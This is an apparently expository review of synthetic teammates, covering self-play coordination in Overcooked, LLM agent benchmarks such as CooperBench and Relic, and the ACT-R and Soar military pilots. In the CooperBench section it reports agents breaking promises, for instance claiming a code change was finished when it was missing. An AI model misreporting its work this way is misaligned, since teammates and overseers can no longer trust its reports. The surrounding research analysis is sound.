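Hu, Lerer, Peysakhovich and Foerster illustrated the problem in 2020 with a game in which two players each pull one of ten levers without communicating. If they pull the same lever, both receive its reward, and otherwise they get nothing. Nine of the levers look alike and give a reward of 1.0, while the tenth gives 0.9.

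The expected reward for pulling a lever is its reward multiplied by the chance that the partner pulls it too. Suppose an untrained policy happens to pull one of the 1.0 levers 12% of the time and every other lever slightly less than 10%. Its partner is a copy, so it has the same bias. The expected reward is then 0.12 for the favoured lever, just under 0.10 for the other 1.0 levers and just under 0.09 for the 0.9 lever. Training makes the policy pull the favoured lever more often, which raises that lever's expected reward further, until both copies pull it every time and get the maximum score of 1.0.

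Another training run would settle on a different lever. Two agents from separate runs match about one time in nine, for an average score of 0.11. They would score 0.9 every time if both had learned to pull the 0.9 lever, which is the only one that separately trained agents can both pick out without communicating. Self-play doesn't teach them to pull it, because two copies of the same agent can score higher with another lever.

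Self-play agents in Overcooked also settle on arbitrary conventions. One kitchen, Coordination Ring, is a loop, and Zhang and colleagues found that some of their self-play agents preferred to circulate clockwise and others anticlockwise. Researchers test how well agents work with unfamiliar partners through cross-play, which pairs agents from separate training runs of the same method. In the experiments by Kang and colleagues, self-play agents scored 287 in this kitchen with copies of themselves and 41 in cross-play. In Forced Coordination, where the chefs have to pass things to each other, the scores were 200 and 10. But in Asymmetric Advantages they were 500 and 499, so self-play is a problem only where there are several good ways to divide the work.

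Cross-play pairs agents from separate runs of the same training method, so it is a useful first test of whether an agent can work with a person it has not trained with. Agents that do well in cross-play may still fail with people.

### Better practice partners

Practising with real people would be the most direct remedy, but nobody can play millions of games. Designers can instead train a network on recordings of human play to predict what a person would do in each situation, a method called behaviour cloning. The clone can be the teammate itself or the practice partner for an RL agent, as it was for Carroll and colleagues in 2019. Their small set of recordings is still in use. Zhang and colleagues, who use clones only to test their agents, trained one for each kitchen on three to five recorded games. A clone has little basis for predicting what a person would do in situations that the recorded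 players never encountered. Sheng and Paleja (2026) add in *Beyond Partner Diversity* that each new task and each extra person on the team requires new recordings.

Fictitious Co-Play, which Strouse and colleagues published in 2021, needs no human data. The designer trains several self-play agents from different random starting weights and saves a copy of each at an early, a middle and a late stage. A new agent then trains with partners drawn at random from these frozen copies. The late copies have different conventions, and the early ones are clumsy, so they stand in for beginners. When Kang and colleagues reran the method with 30 partners, its agents scored higher than self-play agents with strangers in Coordination Ring (166 versus 41) but lower with their own copies (159 versus 287).

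Any such population is limited to the partners that training happened to produce. Later methods were designed to make the partners more varied. Maximum Entropy Population training (MEP), for example, gives partners extra reward for actions that are unusual in the group. That doesn't guarantee variety. In one kitchen, Zhang and colleagues found that two of the eight MEP partners behaved almost identically, with a difference of 0.005 on a measure where 0 means no difference.

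Other-Play, the method for which Hu and colleagues devised the lever game, changes the training objective instead of collecting partners. The designer lists the game's symmetries, which are the ways of relabelling it that leave the rules unchanged. In the lever game, these are all the ways of shuffling the nine 1.0 levers. During training, the software applies a random relabelling φ to the partner's policy, and the agent maximises the average of J(π, φ(π)). A policy that always pulls one particular 1.0 lever is then paired with a partner that pulls a random one, so it scores 0.11 on average. Shuffling doesn't affect a policy that pulls the 0.9 lever, which still scores 0.9, so the agent learns to pull that lever.

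Other-Play works if the designer knows the symmetries and those symmetries account for the conflicting conventions. In a kitchen with one pot nearer the door, the clockwise and anticlockwise routes are different, so no relabelling turns one into the other. Two agents that have not trained together can still choose different routes. Chirra and colleagues reproduce results from six kitchens in Overcooked V2, a harder successor to the game, where Other-Play agents scored between 121 and 175 with their own copies but between −11 and 62 with agents they had not trained with.

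### New kitchens as well as new partners

Jha and colleagues took another approach in 2025, called cross-environment cooperation. Their agent practises only with a copy of itself, but software generates a new kitchen for each game. A habit such as always going clockwise is of little use in a kitchen with no loop, so the agent has to learn more general rules, such as keeping out of its partner's way.

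Zhang and colleagues tested this with a simple task in which two agents must meet at one of two goals. Self-play and Fictitious Co-Play both failed when the goals moved to new places. The cross-environment agent coped with new places but did worse with new partners, which shows that it had still formed private conventions. Zhang and colleagues therefore varied both the partners and the environments. They trained six self-play agents across many kitchens, saved early, middle and late copies of them, and trained a new agent with these copies as partners, also across many kitchens. With new partners and new goals, it scored about twice as high as the agent trained with varied environments alone.

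Seventy-three people recruited online then each played in one of two kitchens, for 200 steps with each of six agents in random order. The combined method earned a significantly higher score than all five others, including Fictitious Co-Play, MEP and the cross-environment agent. Participants also rated it as more adaptive and less frustrating. The result is more impressive because the combined agent had never trained in either kitchen, while the four methods without varied environments had trained in the kitchen they were tested in. But each person played only one short game with each agent, so the study does not show how the pairs would do with practice.

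To generate new kitchens, the designer must be able to change the simulator. The state blocking method of Kang and colleagues avoids this by changing how the practice partners are scored in the existing kitchen. Each partner loses points for coming near a particular state, such as standing on a certain square, and has to find another way to do its job. The agent in training has no such penalty and isn't told what its partner is avoiding. Blocking an essential state, such as picking up a plate, makes the partner useless, so the software gradually learns to block those states less often.

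The advantage of state blocking is clearest in a task where four agents must each reach a different goal, and can divide the goals in 24 ways. Self-play agents scored 990 with copies of themselves but 77 with strangers. With state blocking, they scored 982 and 957. In Coordination Ring, state blocking scored 316 with strangers, almost twice the score of Fictitious Co-Play.

Kang and colleagues also ran a study with 40 people. Each person played 35 one-minute games, one with each of seven methods in each of five kitchens. Participants did not know which agent they were playing with, and the order varied. State blocking scored highest in all five kitchens, with the fewest collisions per delivery and the best ratings for smooth teamwork. Part of its lead may come from tuning, because Kang and colleagues chose its two main settings separately for each kitchen.

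### Working out who the partner is

An agent trained with many partners may settle on one cautious style that is tolerable to all of them. It could do better by recognising what sort of partner it has and adjusting. The usual method is to train part of the network to predict, from the recent history of the game, something that depends on the partner.

Zhang and colleagues' agent predicts the next state of the kitchen, which it can do well only if it anticipates its partner's move. After training, they could tell from the network's internal numbers whether the partner was an early, middle or late copy, and more accurately as the game went on. The agent used this information. For example, when it held the last onion needed for a distant pot and a nearer pot still needed two, it tended to use the nearer pot if its partner was skilled, relying on the partner to add the other onion. With a poor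 partner, it tended to walk to the distant pot and make sure of one soup. With human players, its estimate of skill only loosely matched how experienced they said they were. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the network picks up a partner's general skill more than specific intentions.

Sheng and Paleja use the prediction to steer the team. They first train a pool of simulated teams, with a bonus for actions that prompt a teammate to follow up. If putting an onion on a shared counter raises the predicted chance of a useful response from 20% to 60%, the bonus is 0.4 before averaging over teammates. A second network then learns to judge which team in the pool the current game most resembles, and a score for the game follows from this:

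Q = p₁S₁ + p₂S₂ + … + p_M S_M

where M is the number of teams in the pool, each p is the estimated resemblance to a team, and each S is how well that team performed, from 0 to 1. Suppose there are two teams, with S of 0.9 and 0.3. If the game looks 25% like the good team and 75% like the poor one, Q is 0.45. If it later looks half like each, Q is 0.60, and the agent in training earns a bonus proportional to the 0.15 gain. The agent can only steer towards ways of working that are in the pool, so it will miss a better one that people prefer but the simulated teams never found. TALENTS, a related method, also infers a partner's strategy from play.

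Sheng and Paleja tested the method with 30 people. Ten played one-on-one with an agent, and the other 20 played with one in pairs. In a kitchen that needs a long chain of handovers, single players scored 251 on average with the steering agent, 217 with MEP and 174 with GAMMA, which generates its practice partners from a learned model of play. In a different kitchen, pairs scored 479 with the steering agent, 435 with MEP and 423 with GAMMA. The steering agent significantly outscored both other agents in only these two of the six settings, and ten teams per condition is a small sample. The game waited until every player had chosen an action, so the study did not test whether the agent could keep up with people in real time.

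None of the three human studies included the new method from either of the others, so the three methods can't be ranked. All three studies used Overcooked, a game where players see the whole kitchen and coordinate by moving. An RL policy can send messages if the designer adds a fixed list of them to its actions, but a synthetic drone pilot that gets requests in ordinary English needs some way to understand them.

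### What an LLM teammate consists of

An LLM can already use English, so the developer can build a teammate without training any weights. The model needs a prompt that explains the job, tools that let it act, and a text memory. The prompt for a drone pilot would give the speed and altitude limits and identify who supplies the waypoints. The tools would be commands to set the course or send a message. The model keeps nothing between calls, so the surrounding software must put any information the model needs about its partner into each prompt.

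Changing a language model's prompt can produce a different teammate. Sheng and Paleja made agreeable, extraverted and neurotic kitchen partners from one model, GPT-5-mini, by describing these personalities in the prompt. Training equally distinct partners by reinforcement learning would have required separate training runs or a change to the reward.

The memory is useful only if the agent writes in it. *Unprompted coordination through shared memory in LLM agents* (2026) examines whether agents with shared notes use them to coordinate without being told to. It reports that GPT-6 Astra did so in all 50 simulated worlds and a Google model in none. In the main experiment, the agents differed mostly in whether they wrote notes, since those that found notes generally read them.

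### CooperBench

The best-known test of LLM agents as partners comes from software development. *CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) contains 652 tasks based on 12 real software libraries. Each task is to add two new features that are compatible but tend to involve the same parts of the code. Two agents are assigned one feature each, and neither can see the description of its partner's feature. They work on separate copies of the code and can message each other at any time, with each message appearing in the partner's next prompt. After at most 100 actions each, software merges their changes, and the pair succeeds only if the merged code passes the tests for both features. For comparison, a single agent adds both features.

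In January 2026, pairs of agents built on GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded about 25% of the time, roughly half the rate of one agent working alone. Khatua and colleagues call this the curse of coordination. On a subset of 46 tasks, success fell as the number of agents grew, from 69% with two to 47% with three and 30% with four.

The agents used up to a fifth of their actions to communicate, but pairs with messages were no more successful than pairs without. Messages helped agents avoid editing the same lines, especially when one sent a plan at the very start, but helped less with the design. In one case, two agents agreed exactly who would edit which lines but never discussed the values their code should use, and the merged program failed.

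Khatua and colleagues read through 50 failures to find the causes. In 42%, an agent was told what its partner was doing but didn't take it into account. In 32%, an agent broke a promise, for example by reporting a change as finished when it was missing from the code. The other 26% were failures to communicate, such as leaving a direct question unanswered. A synthetic pilot with these faults could acknowledge a new altitude limit and then violate it.

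CooperBench predicts that these failures will carry over to work with people, on the theory that both kinds of teamwork need the same abilities, but it does not test this. A human partner might notice an unanswered question and ask again, or might trust a false report and make things worse.

### Results with later models

Newer models have narrowed the gap. On 23 May, CooperBench (2026) reported new runs on the full set of tasks. In *Relic*, Du, Zhang and colleagues (2026) identify the model used as GPT-5.5. They also ran a smaller comparison with Claude Opus 4.6 on 47 tasks.

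| Model | One agent | Two equal partners | Two or more agents with added structure |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 | about 50% | 25% | – |
| GPT-5.5 | 56% | 51% | 62% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, 47 tasks | 55% | 28% | 60% |

With GPT-5.5, equal partners did only slightly worse than a single agent, and a team with a leader, a shared task list and a shared notepad did better. The model may not be the only reason for these results, since the May pairs could also share code as they worked. With Claude Opus 4.6, a plain pair still did half as well as a single agent.

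The structure in the bottom row is Relic, a system by Du and colleagues. When agents run into the same problem repeatedly, they can propose a rule, such as requiring a review for every change to shared code. If the team adopts it, the software enforces it. Relic leads a single agent by only two tasks, 28 to 26, but it leads plain pairs by a substantial margin. In a separate experiment, Du and colleagues gave new agents the same rules, either as text alone or as text with enforcement. The agents passed 35% of the test cases with text alone and 41% with enforcement, so telling an LLM agent a rule is less effective than also enforcing it through software.

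Du and colleagues also found that 183 of the 652 tasks were faulty, mostly because the tests required things that the descriptions omitted or left unclear. For example, one description asked for two file formats, but the tests required a third. Without these tasks, Relic's success rate is 79%, against 74% for the GPT-5.5 team with a leader. This comparison favors Relic, because its own developers decided which tasks to exclude, and the exclusions removed 54 of the rival team's successes but only 21 of Relic's. On all 652 tasks, both had a success rate of about 63%.

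Other benchmarks also suggest that coordination has become easier for the strongest models. In *CoCoBench* (2026), which uses simulated physical tasks, average success fell only from 49% with two agents to 43% with four, and it fell less for GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 4.8 than for weaker models. But more capable models do not always cooperate more. *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* tested eight leading models on tasks where helping a teammate had no downside. Some models failed because they lacked competence, and explicit protocols roughly doubled their performance. Others were able to help but didn't, and they improved when they got a small reward for sharing.

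### Language models that write the policy

A language model that is too slow to pick every action in a fast game can instead write a program to do it. Chirra and colleagues gave LLM coding agents the rules of Overcooked V2 and two hours to write a policy that would work with partners others had written independently. But the agents could test a program only with copies of itself, as in self-play. The finished program then played without further help from the model.

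In one kitchen, RL self-play agents scored 154 with copies of themselves and −55 with unfamiliar partners, while programs written by GPT-6 Astra scored 138 with copies and 137 with unfamiliar partners. In all six kitchens, programs by all four main models tested did better with unfamiliar partners than the earlier RL methods did. Programs by different models also worked well together. Earlier in 2026, Hayler and colleagues had found that programs by older models such as GPT-5.2 coordinated poorly even in simple games, but those models had to write their programs in one attempt, whereas Chirra and colleagues let theirs test and revise.

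The lever game illustrates a possible reason this works. RL self-play learns only from the score, which is the same for all nine 1.0 levers. An LLM can read that its partner is a stranger and reason that they will both notice the odd lever. Chirra and colleagues suggest that knowledge the models share from their training text may help them coordinate in this way, much as people rely on a common understanding of what actions mean.

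The models' training data might also have included descriptions of these kitchens, but GPT-6 Astra could not name any of the six, and the agents did well in two others that Chirra and colleagues designed themselves. The programs have not yet played with people. The closest test was in the card game Hanabi, where some partners were bots trained on records of human games.

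## The ACT-R drone pilot and its test in human teams

The ACT-R drone pilot has flown full missions with human teammates in an experiment that compared its crews with all-human ones. The US Air Force Research Laboratory built the pilot, which has about 2,400 productions, and the Cognitive Engineering Research Institute in Arizona ran the experiment. *Synthetic Teammates as Team Players* (Cooke, Demir and McNeese, 2016) gives the fullest account of the experiment.

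### Five components that take turns

Myers divides the pilot into five components:

- Language analysis takes in a message one word at a time and builds a representation of its grammar and meaning. If a later word doesn't fit, the component adjusts the representation instead of going back to the start of the sentence.
- The situation representation is the pilot's picture of the mission. It combines what teammates have written with what the instruments show, such as the aircraft's height and its distance from the next waypoint.
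- Dialogue management keeps track of who owes whom a reply. It classifies "Can I proceed to the next waypoint?" as a question, for example, and stores a chunk recording that someone should answer. It also keeps time, so that the pilot does not repeat a request too soon.
- Language generation chooses a message from a stored set, most of it fixed wording with one or two blanks to fill in.
- The control component moves the mouse, clicks the buttons and types.

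The components share one declarative memory and one production system. For instance, the pilot generates language by retrieving messages from memory. It stores its rules about what makes a good message as chunks, and the most important rule has the highest activation. Activation spreads from the rules to the candidate messages, and the pilot sends the message it retrieves. The situation can change how the rules rank, so the pilot may word the same request differently at different times.

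Since only one production can fire at a time, the components have to take turns. When a component finishes its work, it sets the goal to "empty", and then another can take control. While the pilot is reading a message, it can't adjust the drone's altitude. The situation representation is the exception, since its productions can fire whichever component is in control.

### How the pilot sets a waypoint

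The pilot chooses its next destination from an alphabetical list of 109 waypoints. A plus button moves one place forward in the list and a minus button one place back. Suppose the display shows BEP and the navigator wants BEO. A conventional program would compare the two names in one operation. The steps that the ACT-R pilot goes through appear in Myers, in *An Account of Model Inspiration, Integration, and Sub-task Validation*:

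1. The pilot compares the names letter by letter. B and E match, but O and P differ.
2. It retrieves the part of the alphabet that contains each of the two letters. Its memory holds the alphabet as six chunks, which follow the phrasing of the alphabet song. The letters in the goal buffer spread activation to the right chunks.
3. If the letters are in different chunks, the pilot compares the chunks' positions, numbered from 1 to 6. O and P are in the same chunk, so it goes through that chunk one letter at a time and reaches O first.
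4. BEO therefore comes before BEP, and the pilot moves the mouse to the minus button and clicks.
5. It checks that the display now shows BEO and presses the button that makes it the next destination.

The third step alone needs 18 productions. The longest chunk has seven letters, and the pilot may have to check six of them. Each letter it checks may match the wanted name, the displayed name, or neither.

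The six chunks come from a 1983 model by Klahr, Chase and Lovelace, who timed people as they named the letter before or after a given one. In their model, people search the chunks in order from the start of the alphabet. Myers instead let the pilot retrieve the right chunk directly.

The pilot's use of the other controls is less faithful to human thought. To set the altitude, speed or course, the pilot has to choose between large and small steps up or down. An ordinary function outside ACT-R makes this choice perfectly, so Myers did not have to model mental arithmetic.

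To check the result, Myers compared five people with ten runs of the model, each setting every control 20 times. The model accounted for 98% of the variation in the human data across the time between clicks, the number of clicks and the total time. Part of this agreement is due to the interface, because anyone who takes an efficient route from 1,000 to 3,500 feet needs about the same number of clicks. The test also covered only the controls, with no messages to read, and utility learning and production compilation were switched off.

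### Why the builders wanted human limits

The human-like delays and lapses were mainly meant to prepare trainees for fallible colleagues. Franz's *Synthetic Teammate*, a description of the project on a software company's website, calls human-like behaviour essential for training.

Myers's second reason concerns engineering. Language is a human skill, so a program that must process it under human constraints may come closer to human performance than one that ignores them. The experiment could not test this idea because it had no pilot without those constraints for comparison. Cooke and colleagues also mention a more practical reason, that the Air Force team already had plenty of expertise in ACT-R.

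### The experiment

Seventy students formed 30 teams, ten in each of three conditions. In the synthetic condition, two people flew with the ACT-R pilot. In the control condition, all three crew members were novices. In the expert condition, an experimenter was the pilot and followed a script for requesting and passing on information at the right moment, so this condition tested good coordination as much as good flying.

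Each team flew five 40-minute missions, and the last had many more targets than the others. At each target, the navigator was supposed to describe the waypoint, the pilot and photographer were supposed to agree on a height and speed, and the photographer was supposed to confirm that the photo was good. Cooke and colleagues predicted that the synthetic teams would do worst.

| Average | Synthetic pilot | Novice pilot | Expert pilot |
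|---|---|---|---|
| Team score | 293 | 249 | 398 |
| Pilot's own score | 608 | 765 | 854 |
| Efficiency at targets | 820 | 866 | 939 |
| Observers' rating of teamwork (1 to 5) | 2.25 | 2.26 | 3.17 |
| Status updates | 14.9 | 19.3 | 25.5 |

Expert teams had higher team scores than both synthetic and novice teams, which did not differ significantly from each other (p = .178). But the synthetic pilot flew significantly worse than the novices, and its teams were significantly less efficient at targets. According to Lematta's *Exploratory Team Cognition and Resilience in Human Agent Teaming* (2019), the efficiency score starts at 1,000, falls with every second spent at the target, and drops by another 200 for a missed photo. If no photos were missed, the synthetic teams took about 46 seconds longer per target than the novice teams.

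The novice pilots improved between the first mission and the fourth, while the synthetic pilot got worse. Its scores also varied much more, with a standard deviation of 289 compared with 95 for the novices. An instructor who wants a partner with ordinary human failings would have reason to worry about both results. Cooke and colleagues did not test whether the synthetic pilot's mistakes were ones a person would make.

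The pilot had done much better before the experiment, averaging 889 in 120 test runs with simple software agents as navigator and photographer. That is higher than even the expert pilots scored in the experiment. Self-play agents in Overcooked show a similar drop when they play with partners they didn't train with. The pilot's developers had refined it by hand, but they had also relied on artificial partners whose messages were more predictable than people's.

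### How good is "not significantly different"?

The data don't establish Myers's conclusion that teams with the synthetic pilot perform at the same level as all-human teams. With ten teams in a group, a real difference can easily fail to reach significance. A rough 95% confidence interval, calculated from the p-value, puts teams with the synthetic pilot between about 20 points below the novice teams and 110 points above them. The expert teams were 149 points above the novices. The synthetic pilot could therefore make a team slightly worse than a novice would, or close most of the gap to an expert. To show equality, the researchers would have had to decide in advance how small a difference would be negligible and then run enough teams to rule out anything larger.

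The team score also combines four different penalties, from alarms to missing photos, so teams can get similar totals from quite different missions. Myers gives a similar breakdown for the navigators, which suggests that the two kinds of team lost points in different ways. Navigators with a synthetic pilot lost about 1 point for alarms and 904 for important waypoints, compared with 78 and 682 for those with a novice, although the waypoint difference narrowly missed significance (p = .066). Teams with a synthetic pilot may have set off few alarms but flown too slowly to reach all the targets.

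Four of the synthetic teams' 50 missions have no real score because the pilot stopped interacting with its teammates, even when they wrote to it clearly and in good time. Cooke and colleagues treated these scores as missing and filled them in by multiple imputation, a method that estimates plausible values from the rest of the data. This is reasonable for studying a working pilot, but it leaves out failures that a real crew would face. The effect on the average is probably modest. If the imputed scores were typical and each of the four missions had instead scored zero, the average would fall from 293 to about 270, still above the novice teams. The pilot's 8% failure rate is a more serious problem for a user.

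The participants also had to adapt their language to the pilot. They received written guidance with model messages, such as "Raise altitude above 3000 for H-area," and instructions to avoid abbreviations and misspellings and not to assume that their colleagues were native speakers of English. The navigator was also advised to put everything about a waypoint into one message. If the photographer's request about the current target arrived between two messages about the next one, the pilot might apply the requested altitude to the wrong place, whereas a person would probably work out which target was meant or ask.

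Cooke and colleagues say they could have spent longer on the pilot's comprehension but wanted to move on to studying teamwork. They had earlier switched the whole crew from intercoms to typed messages, partly because the pilot could handle text better than speech. The result therefore applies to people who have learned to write in a way the pilot can process, and doesn't show that the pilot could join an existing crew and follow its usual chat.

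### Two accounts of one experiment

The conference paper by Myers and the final report by Cooke and colleagues appeared in the same year and describe the same 30 teams, but they report performance on different scales. The conference paper gives average penalties of 179 for synthetic teams and 188 for novice teams (p = .286), where lower is better. Each penalty is an average over the four parts of the team score, so multiplying it by four and subtracting the result from 1,000 gives the team score. For the novice teams this is 249, the same as in the final report. For the synthetic teams it is 284 instead of 293, perhaps because the two analyses handled the four lost missions differently.

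The accounts differ more in emphasis. Myers asks whether a synthetic pilot can replace the expert who fills an empty seat in training. For this purpose, the human trainees' performance matters most. Navigators with the synthetic pilot did not differ significantly from those with a novice pilot (p = .658), and photographers' scores did not differ significantly across the three conditions. Myers concludes that the synthetic pilot preserved the value of the training.

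That conclusion needs a different experiment, because the researchers measured how people performed alongside the synthetic pilot but not how well they later performed in an all-human crew, which the training is meant to improve. The novice teams' overall score also did not change significantly over the five missions, so on this measure there was little learning for the synthetic pilot to preserve.

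Cooke and colleagues, who were studying teamwork, put more weight on the pilot's weak flying, slow work at targets and failure to offer information unprompted. The journal version, *Teaming With a Synthetic Teammate* (McNeese, Demir and colleagues, 2018), likewise reports that synthetic teams performed as well as novice teams overall but less efficiently, and says that synthetic agents need further advances to work well in teams. Both emphases are consistent with the results. The team score is somewhat encouraging for an organiser who only needs to fill the pilot's seat, but the other measures in the table matter more to a crew that depends on its pilot to keep everyone informed.

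### What happened to the conversation

The synthetic teams communicated less than the novice teams in both directions, offering fewer status updates and asking about one another's status much less often. In the first mission they made 5.5 such inquiries on average, while the novice teams made 14.2. The novices' average fell to 7.4 by the last mission, which Cooke and colleagues take as a sign that a team is learning to anticipate its members' needs. The synthetic teams' average stayed flat, at a level the novices never got down to. The synthetic teams did repeat requests more often, an average of 0.71 times against 0.47. These counts only partly support Cooke and colleagues' claim that synthetic teams "pulled" information by asking for it more than they "pushed" it by offering it.

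One possible explanation is that people respond in kind. Lematta notes that McNeese's group saw human teammates become less forthcoming with a pilot that did not anticipate what they needed. Another possible explanation is the written guidance, which encouraged a few complete messages in a set form. The experiment can't separate these explanations.

An earlier experiment by Cooke and colleagues makes a third explanation less likely, namely that people write differently simply because they believe their colleague is a machine. The pilot was a human participant in all 20 teams, but the experimenters told half of the teams that it was synthetic. Team scores were almost identical (256 for teams told the pilot was synthetic and 259 for the others), and the number of status updates did not differ significantly. The deception may not have been fully convincing. Afterwards, 90% of the navigators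 and photographers who had been told the pilot was synthetic said they had suspected a person, although Cooke and colleagues think the wording of the question led some of them to say so. *The Impact of Perceived Autonomous Agents on Dynamic Team Behaviors*, by Demir, McNeese and Cooke, also compares teams that differed only in what they had been told, so its "synthetic" condition contains no ACT-R agent.

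*Team Coordination and Effectiveness in Human-Autonomy Teaming* returns to the three kinds of pilot and examines how regular the teams' coordination was over time. According to Lematta's summary of this line of work, very rigid and very loose teams both did worse than those in between, and teams with a synthetic pilot were less flexible than all-human teams. Rigidity would be especially harmful when something goes wrong, and the laboratory next ran experiments on failures.

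### Later studies with a human behind the curtain

Lematta reports on 22 teams that each flew ten missions, in two sessions one or two weeks apart. The experimenters told the navigator and photographer that their pilot was synthetic, but it was a trained researcher in another room who followed rules for what to write. Psychologists call this the Wizard of Oz method.

The experimenters introduced three kinds of problems. Every mission after the first had one display failure and one pilot failure, at different targets. In a display failure, a screen lost information, and a teammate had to supply it. In a pilot failure, the pilot misunderstood a waypoint or flew on before the photographer had taken the picture. In the last mission, a simulated cyberattack made the pilot head for enemy territory, and the crew could stop it only by contacting an intelligence officer, played by another experimenter.

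To find out whether successful teams try more new ways of communicating, Lematta counted messages with new content or a new combination of sender and recipient, leaving out routine exchanges about targets. After excluding three teams, mainly because of data problems, Lematta sorted the remaining 19 by performance. The best teams sent an average of 46 such messages per mission, the middle group 22 and the worst group 36, so trying new things was evidently not enough for a team to do well. Teams also sent more new messages in the early missions, when most of the failures were unfamiliar. However, almost anything a new team writes is new, and teams sent about as many such messages in the first mission, which had no failures, as in the third, which had two.

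These results show how people cope with a partner that has a narrow repertoire and sometimes fails, but they provide little evidence about ACT-R. The experimenters scheduled the pilot's mistakes, which did not result from a chunk whose activation was too low or a production with the wrong utility. The findings would apply equally well to a pilot built with machine learning that had the same limitations.

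The same caution applies to *Assessing Communication and Trust in an AI Teammate* (Bhatti, Demir and colleagues, 2021), which studied how trust relates to offering information before anyone asks for it. Its AI teammate was also played by a person. *The Complex Dynamics of Team Situation Awareness in Human-Autonomy Teaming* covers the same three kinds of trouble as Lematta, and its participants had also been told that the pilot was synthetic and could communicate only in limited ways.

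In slides from a keynote, Cooke says that using a human stand-in lets questions about teamwork guide the development of the technology, instead of the other way round. A researcher can study a cyberattack or a misheard waypoint without first building an agent that fails at a chosen moment. The drawback is that a decade of work on the ACT-R pilot led to only one controlled comparison in which it flew with people.

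The ACT-R pilot's real breakdowns may still have been useful. *Evaluating sociotechnical dynamics in a simulated remotely-piloted aircraft system* analyses four unplanned failures of autonomy in this task and how the crew and its equipment reorganised afterwards. The ACT-R pilot fell silent in four missions, which may be the same events. If so, they are the only failures in this line of research that came from the agent itself.

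## Design effort: what each kind of teammate costs to build and to move to a new task

The ACT-R drone pilot has the best-documented development effort of any synthetic teammate. Myers puts it at more than a decade of work and millions of dollars. The pilot's 2,400 productions average about one per working day for the whole team over ten years. Each production is a rule of only a few lines of code, so typing them in can't have taken most of the time. The team also had to work out what a pilot needs to know, make five components work together and test the result in a live simulation.

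Myers also estimated that the pilot would take over a decade to pay for itself, even on the generous assumption that replacing one member of a three-person crew would cut training costs by 33%. This implies that the pilot cost more than three times as much as a year of training for the whole crew. Software is cheap to copy, so ten sites running the same training would recover the money ten times as fast. But few sites need a pilot for one particular laboratory task, so how soon the cost is recovered depends largely on whether the pilot's parts can be reused in other agents.

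### Which parts carry over

Myers expects the language analysis component to work in most domains. The situation representation would need changes because it mixes general knowledge with knowledge about drones. Dialogue management and language generation are mostly specific to the drone task. The control component is entirely specific to it, since rules for clicking through a list of waypoints don't apply to an interface with different buttons. ACT-R also carries over. It already had models of how long people take to shift their attention, move a mouse and click, which Myers says made it practical to build an agent that operates a graphical display.

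The language component was a large project. Cooke and colleagues report that it had a lexicon of 58,000 words, close to the size of a person's vocabulary, and identified parts of speech correctly 95% of the time in raw text. The best systems of the time reached 97%, but on text that someone had already divided into words and punctuation marks. Most of those systems also had to learn from text that people had labelled by hand. The ACT-R component did not, which saved work in 2016. It was the part of the pilot most worth reusing, but developers would now be least likely to build it because an LLM already comes with a command of English.

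Some of the effort had little to do with ACT-R. Cooke and colleagues describe a "divide-and-conquer" approach in which the Air Force team developed the components separately and then combined them. They call integration with the laboratory's simulation a nontrivial part of the work. Myers advises later builders to connect the agent to its simulation early, and not to develop the components in complete isolation or wait for sample messages from the simulation. A second ACT-R pilot could therefore take much less effort than the first. Myers's group planned to reuse the best parts in an agent for training exercises at an Air Support Operations Center, a much more realistic setting.

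### How much human likeness to pay for

Myers suspects that the pilot's high cognitive fidelity, the close match between its internal steps and a person's, was a major expense. Greater fidelity makes an agent more complex and therefore more expensive. Myers therefore asks whether every application needs high fidelity and, if not, which components could have less.

The waypoint control is a good place to save design effort, since the navigator and photographer don't see the pilot searching its memory of the alphabet and at most notice a delay. A designer could imitate that delay with a timer. The timer would be crude, though, because the ACT-R pilot's delays depend on what else it is doing, and a trainee may need to learn that a busy colleague is slow.

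The case for fidelity is stronger for communication, since trainees deal directly with a pilot that misunderstands a message or forgets a request. The Air Force team had already made one simplification by using an ordinary function for the altitude and speed arithmetic. To find out how many more could be made without making training less effective, researchers would have to fly crews with simpler versions of each component and then measure how well the trainees work with human colleagues.

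### The Soar combat pilots

TacAir-Soar, a set of rules that turns Soar into a military pilot, reached operational use sooner. The University of Michigan and the University of Southern California began developing it in 1992 with funding from DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, according to *Participation of TacAir-Soar in RoadRunner and Coyote Exercises* (Nielsen, Smoot and Dennison). Five years later, it flew every US fixed-wing aircraft in a simulated war that ran continuously for 48 hours. *Automated Intelligent Pilots for Combat Flight Simulation* (Jones, Laird and colleagues, 1999) describes it as able to fly most of the US military's fixed-wing missions.

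These pilots also worked with people. In July 1998 they flew more than 200 sorties in a five-day exercise, many in formations that included human crews in simulators. In a later demonstration, one served as wingman to a human pilot in an F-16 simulator, keeping formation and choosing its own targets.

Two design choices kept the work manageable. The Soar pilots received instrument readings as numbers, so nobody had to model how a pilot's eyes move across a cockpit. They also handled only a limited vocabulary. Military flyers already use standard short phrases on the radio, and commercial speech recognition software turned these into text. Nielsen and colleagues report that a human pilot could lead a Soar wingman into combat after five minutes of vocabulary training.

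Because the wingman's vocabulary was small, the human pilot had to word orders carefully. The first person to lead the wingman worded his orders loosely, and it drifted out of sight. When he told it to turn to heading 270, it asked him to authenticate himself and kept flying straight, because the rules of the exercise required pilots to verify unknown orders. The volunteers who flew with the ACT-R pilot also had to follow written guidance on how to phrase messages, even though its vocabulary was far larger.

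The Air Force wanted the Soar pilots to be indistinguishable from people, but only in their outward behavior. As evidence, Nielsen and colleagues describe a human pilot who lost his flight leader in the confusion of a battle and mistakenly joined up with a Soar aircraft, following it until a controller intervened. This is a weak test, since one F-16 looks much like another from a distance, but it may be the right one for a wingman whose human partner only sees the aircraft and hears it over the radio.

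People still had to collect the knowledge for the rules. Kleiner explains in *Knowledge Acquisition in Support of Artificial Intelligence*, which covers DARPA's related project on synthetic commanders, that military manuals describe in general terms what a commander must do but not how commanders think when they make decisions. The manuals were also hard for programmers to turn into rules, so DARPA set up a separate effort to gather the knowledge. The TacAir-Soar developers linked their rules to the manuals and expert interviews that supported them, and asked experts to judge the resulting behaviour. Anyone who changes the rules or the doctrine has to update those links.

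### From fighters to helicopters

The best account of moving a rule-based agent to a new task is *Flexible Group Behavior*, by Hill, Gratch and Rosenbloom, which comes from the same group of projects. Researchers used the model of a fighter pilot to fly helicopters. Helicopter missions need much more coordination than fighter missions, so although the change had looked small, the first attempts failed in highly visible ways.

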